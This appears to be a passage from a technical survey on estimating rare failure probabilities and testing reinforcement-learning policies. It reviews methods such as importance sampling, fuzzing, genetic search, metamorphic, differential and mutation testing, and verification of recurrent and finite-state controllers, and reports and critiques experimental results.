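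The tests used the standing task and a driving simulator in which hitting a wall counted as a failure. The savings in finding a first failure are medians over five agents, so they do not exactly match the ratios of the other columns.

| Task | Aim | Ordinary runs | Runs with predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
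| Driving | estimate the risk to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Standing | estimate the risk to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The predictor saves fewer runs in estimating a risk than in finding a failure, because the sample has to represent all the ways the agent can fail. Even so, measuring the standing agent's risk by ordinary sampling would have taken more runs than training it, which took fewer than 300,000. The predictor also helped to choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the standing agent by ordinary sampling, 36 never failed, so the results could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they chose a version more than three times as reliable.

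The method depends on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final agent. If training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate it as unlikely, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary sampling in parallel and relying on it if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the computation. Changing only the starting conditions also does nothing to produce failures that depend on bad luck later in a run.

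### Events as rare as one in a billion

More recent methods can also change the probabilities during a run. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a language model's own random choices lead to a particular kind of output. The model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each choice affects the next, as in a run of a policy. The method modifies a copy of the model until the rare output becomes common, samples from the copy, and reweights the results. During training, it monitors the weights and keeps the copy closer to the original if they become unstable.

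Classical methods often approach a rare event in stages, using a score for how close each sample came to it. Uesato and colleagues could not do this because they knew only whether each run failed. Yang, Mittal and colleagues need no examples of the event because they use a separate training signal that indicates which changes make it more likely.

The tests covered more than 300 events, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events that depended on which tokens appeared and had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. With only 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95 per cent of estimates for events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. This is imprecise, but 128 ordinary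 samples would almost never include the event. The experiments hold the prompt fixed, so they measure only the risk from randomness in the model's output. Tests of a robot would also have to cover the randomness of its environment.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates the error rates of language models on tests that they almost always pass. It finds that failures are concentrated in small parts of the range of questions, which makes importance sampling effective. Importance sampling would not help if failures were spread evenly over all conditions.

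### Learning a model that can be checked

Simulated runs can also supply the transition probabilities that an exact model checker needs. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train a neural network to group continuous states into a finite number of abstract ones. Their experiments used between 512 and 65,536 abstract states. They also learn the probabilities of moving between these states, and train a simpler, "distilled" policy that imitates the original but takes only the abstract state as input. A model checker can then analyse the learned model under the distilled policy.

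The guarantee depends on the transition loss $L$. For each state and action that the distilled policy encounters, one compares the real distribution over the next abstract state with the model's, using the largest difference in the probability of any event. $L$ is the average of these differences. If $Q$ is the discounted probability of reaching a goal or an unsafe state in the real environment, and $\bar Q$ is the corresponding probability in the model, then

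$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|Q(s,a) - \bar Q(\phi(s),a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the abstract state for $s$. The proof assumes that the agent keeps returning to the same long-run mix of states, which is true of tasks that restart after each episode. Rewards must be bounded, and no abstract state may combine states with different labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The result applies only to the distilled policy. It is also an average over visited states, so the model may still be badly wrong about a state that the agent seldom reaches.

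One can estimate an upper bound on $L$ without knowing the real transition probabilities. It is enough to record the probability the model gave to each next state that occurred. By a formula like the one for counting failures, about 33,400 steps give an error of at most 0.01 with 99.5 per cent confidence. This calculation treats the steps as independent draws from the long-run distribution, although consecutive steps of a run usually depend on each other.

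The measured losses have so far been too large for the guarantee to be useful. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training method and report losses between 0.13 and 0.65 on five standard tasks, with a discount factor of 0.99. The formula multiplies these by 99, giving bounds between 13 and 64. Since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, these bounds are uninformative. Guaranteeing an average difference of at most one percentage point would require a loss of about 0.0001.

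The true losses may be much smaller, because the estimate counts randomness as error. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and the model describes this perfectly, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. Model checking the learned models gave discounted failure probabilities of 3.2 per cent for balancing a pole on a cart and 7.0 per cent for landing a spacecraft. Without a meaningful bound, these figures are only predictions, and an engineer should check them against simulated runs.

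### Whole runs and single photographs

Estimating a classifier's accuracy from a test set relies on the same mathematics. With 18,445 independent photographs, a tester can measure accuracy to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* also applies sampling to the classifier's formal property, by estimating the proportion of inputs that violate it. For a policy, each independent sample is a whole run, so if each run has 1,000 steps, the same precision requires over 18 million decisions.

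Counting correct decisions would take less computation than simulating whole runs, but it can mislead. The taxi network was 98.4 per cent accurate, yet it always violated its fuel requirement. For this reason, *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) recommends evaluating neural policies by statistical model checking of whole runs.

After retraining a classifier, an engineer can test it on the same photographs, although reusing them makes the results too optimistic. Recorded runs of an old policy, however, do not show which states a new policy will reach. The engineer could weight each run by the ratio of its actions' probabilities under the new and old policies, but this ratio is a product over every step, so the estimate can become unreliable for long runs. If both policies are deterministic, a run has zero weight when they disagree at any step. In practice, the engineer has to simulate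 new runs after changing the policy.

Learned models have the same problem. In an example from *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a delivery agent trained in a main corridor switches to a shortcut that its model wrongly predicts to be safe, because the agent has never encountered the forklifts there. *Deep SPI* (2025) addresses this by keeping each new policy close to the previous one, and proves guarantees on the model's quality under that restriction.

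### When the simulator is wrong

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the real floor is slippery enough to raise the fast robot's crash probability to 4.8 per cent, a million runs in the original simulator will still give an interval of about 2.1 to 2.2 per cent, and further runs will only narrow it around the wrong figure.

The tester can correct for some changes in conditions by reweighting the existing runs, without simulating new ones. If fog becomes ten times as common, the estimate for the robot that crashes only in fog rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. This works only if the tester knows how common fog has become and the simulator included fog.

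Trials with a physical robot avoid the simulator's errors, but they are too slow for most of the sample sizes above. They may also provide less information than an equal number of independent samples. For example, a hundred trials on one clear morning share the same weather, so they do not cover the range of conditions the robot will meet over a year.

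## Experiments with software testing techniques

A tester who wants only to find failures, not to measure how common they are, can use far fewer runs, because the runs do not have to represent ordinary conditions. Software engineers have long had techniques for generating such tests, judging the results and checking whether a set of tests is thorough. Researchers adapted most of these techniques to classifiers before adapting them to policies.

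### What a test case is

For a classifier, a test case is usually an input together with its correct label. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define a test case for a policy as a pair

$$x = (s_0, k)$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which the run starts and $k$ is a random seed. A simulator gets its chance events from a formula that produces random-looking numbers, and the seed determines all of them. If the policy always takes its most probable action, the pair fixes the whole run, so the tester can repeat it exactly. The test oracle then gives a verdict on that run, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass:

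$$O(x, \pi) = TC(\text{run}(x,\pi)) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $TC$ is the testing criterion, such as "the run contains a collision". For the delivery robot, "start at the blind corner with seed 7" is one test case. Seed 7 might put a person behind the corner, while seed 8 leaves it empty. A pass shows only that the robot avoided a collision from that starting point with that seed.

Testers don't agree on what counts as a failure, even for the same task. In Cart-Pole, a policy pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a run as failed if the pole tilts too far or the cart leaves the track. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a run as failed only if the cart leaves the track, which could cause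 damage, and treat a fallen pole as a normal ending. Betten and colleagues tested policies for simplified arcade games and counted a run as failed if the game ended within ten steps. Readers therefore can't directly compare the numbers of faults in different papers.

### Genetic search over runs

Genetic search imitates evolution. To test an ordinary program, it starts with a population of inputs, keeps those that come closest to causing a failure, and produces new ones by combining or slightly changing them. STARLA, the tool by Zolfagharian and colleagues, applies this method to whole runs of an agent. It combines two runs by joining the beginning of one to the end of the other.

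Joining two runs can produce one that is physically impossible, for example if the cart is moving left at the cut in one run and right in the other. STARLA therefore joins runs only where the agent rates the two states alike. It sorts the agent's estimate of future reward for each action into intervals of a fixed width, and two states match if their estimates fall into the same interval for every action. With a width of 10, for example, estimates of 42 and 47 count as equal, but 47 and 52 do not. Wider intervals make matches easier to find but less exact.

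The search uses three scores to favour runs with a low reward, runs that a separately trained program predicts to be failures, and runs in which the agent only slightly preferred its chosen action to the next best one. To save time, STARLA simulates the joined runs only after the search is over. If the policy then chooses a different action from the one in the joined run, STARLA gives it the state from that run instead of the simulator's current state. If the policy still chooses a different action, STARLA discards the run.

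This substitution is questionable. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend it by reporting that the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94 per cent of cases in Cart-Pole. But state vectors within that distance can differ in direction by up to 41 degrees, and cosine distance ignores their magnitude. A state with the cart twice as far from the centre and moving twice as fast, and with the pole's angle and speed also doubled, would count as identical. Some of the failing runs may therefore not occur in the closed loop without the substitution.

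The experiments compared STARLA with random testing, which starts runs from random states, on Cart-Pole and a version of Mountain Car. With about 5,400 runs on Cart-Pole, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures and random testing found 1,789. With about 2,900 runs on Mountain Car, the averages were 466 and 390. STARLA's advantage shrank to 25 per cent on Cart-Pole and 11 per cent on Mountain Car when the budget also included the random runs it needs to get started.

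These agents failed so often that a tester would have little need for a sophisticated search to find failures. On Cart-Pole, a third of the random runs failed, and the agent kept the pole up for an average of only 124 out of 200 steps.

### Fuzzing and a failed replication

A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of slightly altered inputs, and typically keeps those that make the program execute new parts of its code. A policy's code is the same network at every step, so "new code" has no useful equivalent. In 2022, Pang and colleagues proposed MDPFuzz, which looks for new sequences of states instead. It estimates how familiar a run is from

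$$d = p(s_0) \prod_{t} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

where $p$ is a probability density fitted to earlier runs. Each fraction estimates how usual a transition is. MDPFuzz keeps an altered starting state if the resulting run is unfamiliar or earns less reward than the run from the original state. It alters most often those starting states for which a small change makes a large difference to the reward.

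Pang and colleagues reported that the familiarity score helped find more faults. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the published code. In a task where several agents must spread out without colliding, the program stored the state at the end of each run instead of the start, so new runs began where old ones had finished. The familiarity score appeared to help on this task only while such bugs remained. Once they were fixed, a simpler fuzzer that ignored familiarity found more faults in three of the four original tasks.

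Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote MDPFuzz from its published description and tested it on seven tasks, with 5,000 runs for each method. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six tasks, but the simpler fuzzer always found at least as many faults as MDPFuzz. It found 175 per cent more on a simulation of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system and 33 per cent more in CARLA, a driving simulator. On most tasks, MDPFuzz spent more time calculating familiarity than running the policy. None of 20 other parameter settings gave MDPFuzz a clear advantage.

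Lunar Lander, in which a policy has to land a spacecraft, was the only task where neither fuzzer beat random testing. Its policy was also the most reliable, failing from only about 0.5 per cent of starting conditions. Mazouni and colleagues tried four million evenly spaced starting conditions and found that the failures were clustered. A fuzzer should have exploited this by searching near the failures it had found, so the result suggests a weakness in how these fuzzers alter their inputs.

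### Looking for different kinds of failure

Many failing runs may have the same cause, so Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find different kinds of failure with MAP-Elites, an algorithm from robotics. The tester chooses two measurements of a policy's behaviour during a run. For Lunar Lander, these were the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. MAP-Elites divides the possible values into a 50-by-50 grid, keeps the run with the lowest reward in each cell, and alters the starting conditions of these runs to produce new ones.

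With 5,000 runs per method, MAP-Elites found 30 per cent more faults than random testing on Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot on rough ground, and 12 per cent more on a taxi task. On Lunar Lander it found up to 206 per cent more, and its failures filled 189 per cent more cells. On the other two tasks, its failures filled about as many cells as those found by random testing.

Even on Lunar Lander, the diversity of the failures depended on how it was measured. The failures were diverse in how the spacecraft touched down, but their final states were up to 30 per cent closer together than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft landed in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. The number of faults an engineer would see therefore depends on whether the aim is to improve the landing or to flatten the ground.

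### Failures that reward does not reveal

Most of these methods use low reward as a sign that a failure is near, but this sign may be missing for a well-trained policy. In Cart-Pole, for example, every run that passes earns 500 points, whether the pole almost fell or never moved.

Lin and colleagues therefore designed a method, PRT, that does not use the reward. The tester specifies where the task is hardest, such as at the highest starting speeds, and PRT then spreads tests evenly, beginning in that region. Suppose a starting condition is a number between 0 and 1, the hard region is at the ends, and there are already tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes near 1, which is 0.3 away from the nearest existing test, and the one after that goes near 0.5.

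The tested agents each failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random runs. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure. CureFuzz is another fuzzer that looks for novelty, and G-Model trains a generative model to propose starting conditions. Humanoid is a simulated walking robot.

| Task | Random testing | PRT | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | MAP-Elites | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
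| Cart-Pole | 492 | 63 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 | 658 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 70 | 616 | 614 | 567 | 836 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 444 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 | over 96,000 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 | 4,008 |

On Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander, all four established methods took longer than random testing to find a first failure. On Lunar Lander, the reward was misleading because some safe landings scored poorly. MAP-Elites had found far more faults than random testing on Lunar Lander in the earlier experiment, which counted all the faults after 5,000 runs. Once MAP-Elites has one failure, it finds many similar ones nearby, but this does not help it find the first.

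MDPFuzz looks best on Mountain Car, where low rewards surround the failures. But its count of 96 tests excludes the 2,000 passing runs that Lin and colleagues generated at random to prepare it. At this agent's failure rate, 2,000 random runs have about a 67 per cent chance of including a failure, so the preparation alone would often have found one.

PRT depends on the tester's knowledge. Lin and colleagues expected Mountain Car to be hardest when the car started in the middle of the valley, but the failures came from starting points some way to the right, which made PRT slower. It still needed only a fifth as many tests as random testing. On Humanoid, whose starting condition consists of 47 numbers, PRT's advantage over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites was not statistically significant.

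### Tests that work for more than one policy

Programmers normally rerun old tests after changing a program. Recorded runs of an old policy are of little use for testing a new one, but a tester can reuse their starting states and seeds. These may no longer be good tests, because the search selected them for making the old policy fail.

Betten and colleagues generated candidate tests and ran 15 policies on each. They scored each test by the share of policies that failed it, but gave it zero if every policy failed. They then kept the highest-scoring test in each cell of a grid, much as MAP-Elites does, and evaluated the selected tests on 20 other policies not used in the selection.

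The extent to which one policy's failures carried over to others varied greatly between games. In Space Invaders, the evaluation policies failed 88 per cent of the time on tests that a single policy had failed, but in Breakout they failed only 24 per cent of the time. Using 15 policies to choose the tests raised the failure rate by about 5 to 17 percentage points across the four games. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of policies, while each additional policy raises the failure rate by less than the one before.

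The method keeps a test only if at least one policy passes it, so it discards any test that reveals a fault shared by all 15 policies. Betten and colleagues adopted this rule because a test that every policy fails may be impossible to pass.

### Failures that no policy could avoid

Suppose a test starts the delivery robot one metre from a person, moving towards them at two metres per second. If its brakes can slow it by one metre per second every second, it needs two metres to stop and will hit the person whatever the policy does. The run violates the specification even though the policy has made no mistake. Classifier tests seldom have this problem, because a correctly labelled photograph always has a correct answer.

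A tester can show that a failure was avoidable by finding another policy that passes the same test. Betten and colleagues found such a policy for about 40 to 90 per cent of their candidate tests, depending on the game and how they generated the tests. They suspect that many of the rest were impossible to pass. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using only starting conditions that they had checked were solvable, and they published extra agents so that others could confirm it.

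With a fixed seed, even a test that another policy passes may be unfair. Suppose a robot reaches a blind corner, and with seed 7 a person steps out at once and is gone a moment later. A robot that waits one step passes, and one that drives on fails. Neither robot can see round the corner, and with another seed waiting would be the mistake, so avoiding the failure other than by luck would require knowing the seed. To judge the decision fairly, a tester has to run many seeds from the same starting state, which takes as many runs as estimating a probability.

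An earlier review by Mazouni and colleagues lists translated safety requirements, metamorphic relations and differential testing as ways to decide whether a test has passed. The last two can help when the best achievable outcome is unknown.

### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing compares two executions of a program instead of checking one against a known answer. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, defines a metamorphic relation for a program $P$ as

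$$\forall x, y: \quad r_i(x,y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

If two inputs are related by $r_i$, their outputs must be related by $r_o$. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier for cats: nobody can define a cat completely, but a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat. It adapts such relations to an agent's states and actions.

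A natural relation to test is that a robot should take the mirrored action in a mirrored situation. Checking single decisions against this relation can give the wrong result. A robot that alternates forever between left and right turns in front of a wide obstacle satisfies the relation, because its two turns mirror each other, while a robot that always turns left violates it even though it gets round the obstacle.

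π-fuzz, a tool by Eniser and colleagues, compares the outcomes of whole runs. As Mazouni and colleagues explain in their work on fault diversity, it makes a problem easier, for example by removing an obstacle. If the policy solves the original problem but fails the easier one, it has a fault. The failure must have been avoidable, because the route that worked with the obstacle would still work without it.

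The relation produces no false alarms if the second problem is easier and the outcome doesn't depend on chance. In a random simulator, removing an obstacle may change the order in which the program draws its random numbers, so the robot may fail the easier problem by chance. The relation can also miss faults, since a policy that fails both versions satisfies it. *Gimitest* notes that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

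Someone also has to devise the relations. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), which studies robots whose models turn camera images and natural-language instructions into actions, discusses general patterns that each cover many relations. In one pattern, the second output should be a subset of the first.

### Differential testing

In differential testing, testers give the same input to several programs that should do the same thing, such as compilers for the same language. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. Researchers have compared image classifiers in the same way. But two good reinforcement learning policies may take different actions in the same situation. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Testers therefore have to compare the results of whole runs rather than individual actions.

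He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, compare total rewards. They first use CureFuzz to look for crashes and other failures, and record all the runs. From these records they train a second agent, the challenger, without any further simulation. They then start both agents in the same state and report an "optimality bug" if

$$R(\text{challenger}) > R(\text{agent under test}) + \delta$$

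In their experiments $\delta$ was zero, so any difference in the challenger's favour counted.

The best type of challenger revealed an average of about 2,500 bugs per task in two hours of testing on each of five tasks. In a deterministic environment, each bug is real in the strict sense that the agent's policy is not optimal. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward from every starting state, and the agent earned less than the challenger from one of them. But the shortfall may be trivial, such as reaching the goal one step later.

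The number of bugs is also weak evidence of which agent is better. On Acrobot, where a policy swings up a jointed pendulum, the challenger earned slightly less reward on average than the agent under test, yet it revealed 5,450 bugs. If the two agents swapped roles, the original agent would presumably reveal many bugs in the challenger.

He and colleagues also tested a version of a hopping task with random gusts of wind. They ran both agents five times from each starting state and reported a bug only if the challenger did significantly better at the 5 per cent level. They found 88 bugs, compared with 1,739 on the task without wind. The number fell partly because each comparison took five times as many runs. The test will also report a bug in up to one in 20 comparisons between equally good agents, so a long search will produce some false alarms.

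The bugs were useful in training. He and colleagues retrained each agent on the runs in which the challenger had done better, and its average reward rose on all five tasks. They then repeated the tests that the original agents had failed and also looked for new failures with CureFuzz:

| Task | Failures before retraining | Same tests after retraining | New search after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
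| Cart-Pole | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 167 | 0 | 37 |
| Acrobot | 1,184 | 118 | 265 |
| Hopper | 154 | 40 | 106 |
| Walker2D | 252 | 6 | 105 |

On Walker2D, a two-legged walking task, retraining removed 98 per cent of the failures in the old tests, but a new search still found 42 per cent as many failures as before retraining. An engineer who only repeats old tests will overestimate the improvement.

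### An oracle for the training program

A bad policy may be the result of a bug in the program that trained it. Such bugs are hard to notice, because a faulty training program usually still produces a policy, and even a correct one produces different policies each time. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, designed an oracle for these programs. (This is not the Zhang of the 2019 count.)

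One test oracle for reinforcement learning programs uses 20 simple generated systems. For each system, control theory supplies a good controller and a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose decrease over time is used to prove stability. The program under test trains an agent on each system, with a higher reward when the Lyapunov function is lower. The oracle then starts each agent in 800 random states and checks whether the function falls after one step. It accepts an agent if the function falls from a large enough share of these states, and accepts the program if enough of the 20 agents pass.

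The experiment used 112 versions of three standard training programs, and half of the versions had deliberately inserted bugs. Three people also judged the versions by looking at recorded runs on two ordinary tasks.

| Judge | False alarms | Missed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, average of 15 settings | 5.2% | 44.3% |
| Oracle, setting that missed the fewest bugs | 26.8% | 19.6% |
| Three people | 67.9% | 32.1% |

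The people did no better than chance, since they flagged the same share of correct versions as of faulty ones. But they spent only about half a minute on each recorded run, and one suspicious run out of six was enough to flag a version.

The oracle's false-alarm rates are also less reliable than they look, because the 56 correct versions are copies of three programs with harmless instructions added. At the setting that missed the fewest bugs, the oracle rejected all 15 correct versions of one program, TD3, and none of the other 41. False alarms therefore depend heavily on the program, and three programs are too few to predict the rate for a fourth. Passing the oracle's check would not show that a particular policy is safe either, because a correct program can still train a bad policy.

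### Planting faults to judge a test suite

If a set of tests finds no faults, either there are none or the tests are poor. In mutation testing, an engineer makes many copies of a program, plants a small fault in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and counts how many of these mutants the tests expose, or "kill". For classifiers, researchers plant faults in the training data or the network, for example by removing a layer.

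Some faults are specific to reinforcement learning and affect how the agent explores or how it updates its network from rewards. Zhang and colleagues planted 53 artificial bugs, and 38 were of these kinds. They also restored two real bugs from the history of a widely used library. One confused the record of whether a run had just ended with the record from the previous step. They used the bugs to judge an oracle, but an engineer can use the same method to judge a set of starting states.

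Testing with faults planted in the training program takes a lot of computation, because the engineer has to train a new agent for every mutant (a copy of the program with a planted fault). Training is also random, so a mutant's agent may fail a test that the original agent passes even if the fault made no difference. The engineer therefore has to train several agents with and without the fault and compare the two groups. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon et al., 2023) shows that the choice between reasonable ways of comparing them can determine whether a mutant counts as killed, meaning that the tests detected the fault.

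The amount of computation required has so far kept the experiments small. The oracle required 20 trained agents for each of the 112 versions and took up to 129 hours on a laptop, or about three and a half minutes per agent. Training could be this fast because each system had only two state variables.

### Coverage of neurons, states and transitions

Programmers also judge tests by coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. The corresponding measure for classifiers is neuron coverage, the share of a network's nodes that become active in at least one test. In a preliminary study, *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Trujillo and colleagues tracked neuron coverage and reward as agents learned Mountain Car. They reported that coverage was not enough to draw substantial conclusions about the networks.

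One reason to doubt that neuron coverage suits policies is that it does not depend on the order of the states. If a run that reaches the goal and a run that goes round in circles contain the same states, both activate the same nodes.

Coverage of states and transitions is a more relevant measure. Under the delivery robot's policy, the induced Markov chain has five transitions before the run ends. From the depot, the robot can reach the corner or stay where it is, and from the corner it can reach the door, collide or stay where it is. Twenty deliveries without a collision may cover every transition except the collision. Coverage is then 80 per cent, which correctly shows that the tests are incomplete.

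The number of states and transitions soon becomes unmanageable in larger systems. The full model of three bridges had 50.9 million transitions. For Humanoid, testing only two values for each of the 47 numbers in the starting condition would take $2^{47}$ runs, or about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$. At the speed of the random tests by Lin and colleagues, this would take one computer about 1.4 million years and would cover only starting conditions.

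Researchers usually group states, but the result then depends on how they group them. He and colleagues divided the range of each number in the starting state into five intervals and counted the resulting grid cells that contained a bug. On Walker2D, 1,543 bugs fell into 1,508 cells, so almost every bug had its own cell. When they grouped the Cart-Pole bugs by the similarity of whole runs, they got about 100, 25 or 4 kinds of behaviour, depending on how similar two runs had to be to count as the same kind.

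MDPFuzz avoids a grid by fitting smooth probability densities to states and transitions, but this also becomes slow as the number of variables grows. On Humanoid, it took about nine minutes to analyse one test. Preparing MDPFuzz with 2,000 runs would have taken more than 12 days, so Lin and colleagues switched the calculation off. The grid used by MAP-Elites always has 2,500 cells, however large the state space, but it covers only the two measurements the tester chose.

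| Technique | Version for classifiers | Change needed for policies | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | combine and alter inputs | combine runs that could really happen | joined runs may be unrealistic |
| Fuzzing | alter inputs, keep those with new network activity | alter starting states, keep those with new or worse runs | little guidance when failures are rare |
| Reusable tests | keep a fixed set of labelled inputs | choose starting states that defeat several policies | faults that all the policies share |
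| Metamorphic testing | same label after a harmless change | compare outcomes of easier and harder runs | finding valid relations, allowing for chance |
| Differential testing | compare labels from several networks | compare rewards of whole runs | which differences matter |
| Mutation testing | plant faults in data or network | plant faults in exploration and updates, train repeatedly | cost, and when a mutant counts as killed |
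| Coverage | count active nodes | count states, transitions or behaviours | size, and dependence on the grouping |

### Toy tasks and simulators

Researchers have tested these techniques mainly on small standard tasks. Lin and colleagues list nine environments that appear in more than two papers on testing agents. The most common are Cart-Pole (12 papers), Mountain Car (eight) and Lunar Lander (seven). CARLA, the only one of the nine that closely resembles a commercial application, appears in four. One of STARLA's developers works for the car manufacturer General Motors, but the published experiments use Cart-Pole and Mountain Car.

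Experiments on small tasks can be repeated many times, which let Mazouni and colleagues show in their replication that MDPFuzz's familiarity score did not help. But a method's rank can change completely between small tasks. MDPFuzz needed the fewest tests of any method on Mountain Car and the most on Cart-Pole, so neither result is a good guide to how it would perform on a delivery robot.

Most of the experiments also remove randomness. Lin and colleagues, for example, run every test with the same seed. This makes the methods easier to compare but leaves out a large part of what makes policies hard to test. If a robot fails in a random 1 per cent of runs from a certain starting state, a test with a single seed has a 99 per cent chance of missing the failure.

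All these comparisons use a simulator to determine whether a run has failed. If it models the brakes wrongly, some reported faults would not occur on a real robot and some real ones would go unnoticed. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest searching for failures in a simulator and then executing the most promising runs on real hardware. This would test the simulator as well as the policy, but they ran their own experiments only in simulation.

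## Policies with memory, several agents and language-model agents

Most policies that researchers have verified or tested choose each action from the current state alone, and operate in a small simulated world with no other agents. A delivery robot that cannot see round a corner does better if it remembers what it saw earlier, and in a busy building it shares the corridor with other robots. Agents built on language models remember a whole conversation and act on files and websites. In all these cases, it is harder to determine which states a verifier has to cover.

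### Which memories a policy can really have

A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next. It uses this state and the new observation to choose an action and calculate the next hidden state. Most existing verification methods unroll the network over a fixed number of steps and vary only the observations. Marzari and colleagues object that this leaves out uncertainty about what the agent remembers, and propose a different question.

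Let $f(h,o)$ be the network's output for hidden state $h$ and observation $o$, let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the forbidden outputs, and let $\mathcal{H}^*$ be the hidden states that some real history can produce. The policy violates the rule if

$$\exists h \in \mathcal{H}^*: \quad f(h,o) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

This looks like a step-wise check, but $\mathcal{H}^*$ depends on whole runs, because the environment and the policy's own earlier actions determine which histories can occur. (Strictly, $h$ and $o$ must also be able to occur together, which the definition does not require.)

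Suppose a robot watches a warning lamp. The observation $o$ is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off, and the hidden state consists of two running averages:

$$h_1' = 0.5\,h_1 + 0.5\,o, \qquad h_2' = 0.5\,h_2 + 0.5\,(1-o)$$

The numbers $h_1$ and $h_2$ start at 0 and 1, so they always add up to 1. The policy drives on only if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.5, which never happens. But a tool that bounds each number separately finds only that both lie between 0 and 1. It has to allow for $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, which would require the lamp to have always been on and also always been off, so it reports a false counterexample in which the policy drives on.

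A tool that tracked the sum would avoid the error here, but a real hidden state may contain hundreds of numbers with less obvious relations between them. The environment also rules out some memories. If the lamp always stays on for at least ten seconds, no history contains a brief flash, and a verifier can exclude the corresponding hidden states only if it has a model of the lamp. Marzari and colleagues point out that standard methods cannot separate real memories from impossible ones. Even if they could do so perfectly, listing all the unsafe memories would be at least as hard as the #P counting problems mentioned earlier. Dividing the hidden state into cells soon becomes impractical too, since 64 numbers with only two cells each give about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations.

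### Controllers with a finite memory

An engineer can avoid this problem by using a policy whose memory is small enough to list. A finite-state controller has a finite set of nodes. In node $n$, when it observes $z$, it takes the action $\gamma(n,z)$ and moves to the node $\delta(n,z)$. If $O(s)$ is what the agent observes in state $s$, the controller and a finite POMDP together form a Markov chain of pairs $(s,n)$, with

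$$P\big((s,n),(s',n')\big) = P\big(s,\ \gamma(n,O(s)),\ s'\big) \quad \text{if } n' = \delta(n,O(s))$$

and probability 0 otherwise. A model checker builds only the pairs that can really occur, so false memories do not arise, and it can calculate the failure probability in polynomial time.

Finding a good controller is still undecidable in general, but *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if any policy stays safe with more than a given probability, some finite-state controller does too. The paper's tool, CPLUS, searches for such a controller using a planner that samples possible futures and suggests an action for any given history. A learning algorithm generalises these suggestions into a controller, and Storm calculates the controller's risk. If the risk is too high, Storm returns a set of failing runs. CPLUS then looks in those runs for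 a point where the controller's action differs from the planner's, and revises the controller. Bad suggestions from the planner can make the search fail, but they cannot produce a false guarantee, because Storm checks the final controller.

In one example, a robot moves on a grid of four by three cells and sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. It must avoid bad cells and stay on the grid forever with probability above 0.7. The first controller has one node and always moves right. Four successful moves in a row take the robot off the grid, which alone has probability $0.9^4$, or 0.66. The revised controller has four nodes. It moves right three times and then up and down between two safe cells, which meets the requirement with probability at least $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

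The tests compared CPLUS with PAYNT, which tries controllers of increasing size. In a task where the robot had to go right 50 times and then down, CPLUS found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none in ten minutes. On random grids, where one node was usually enough, PAYNT took about a hundredth of a second. CPLUS did not reach a target of 50 per cent safety on any of the five largest grids, which had only 400 cells each.

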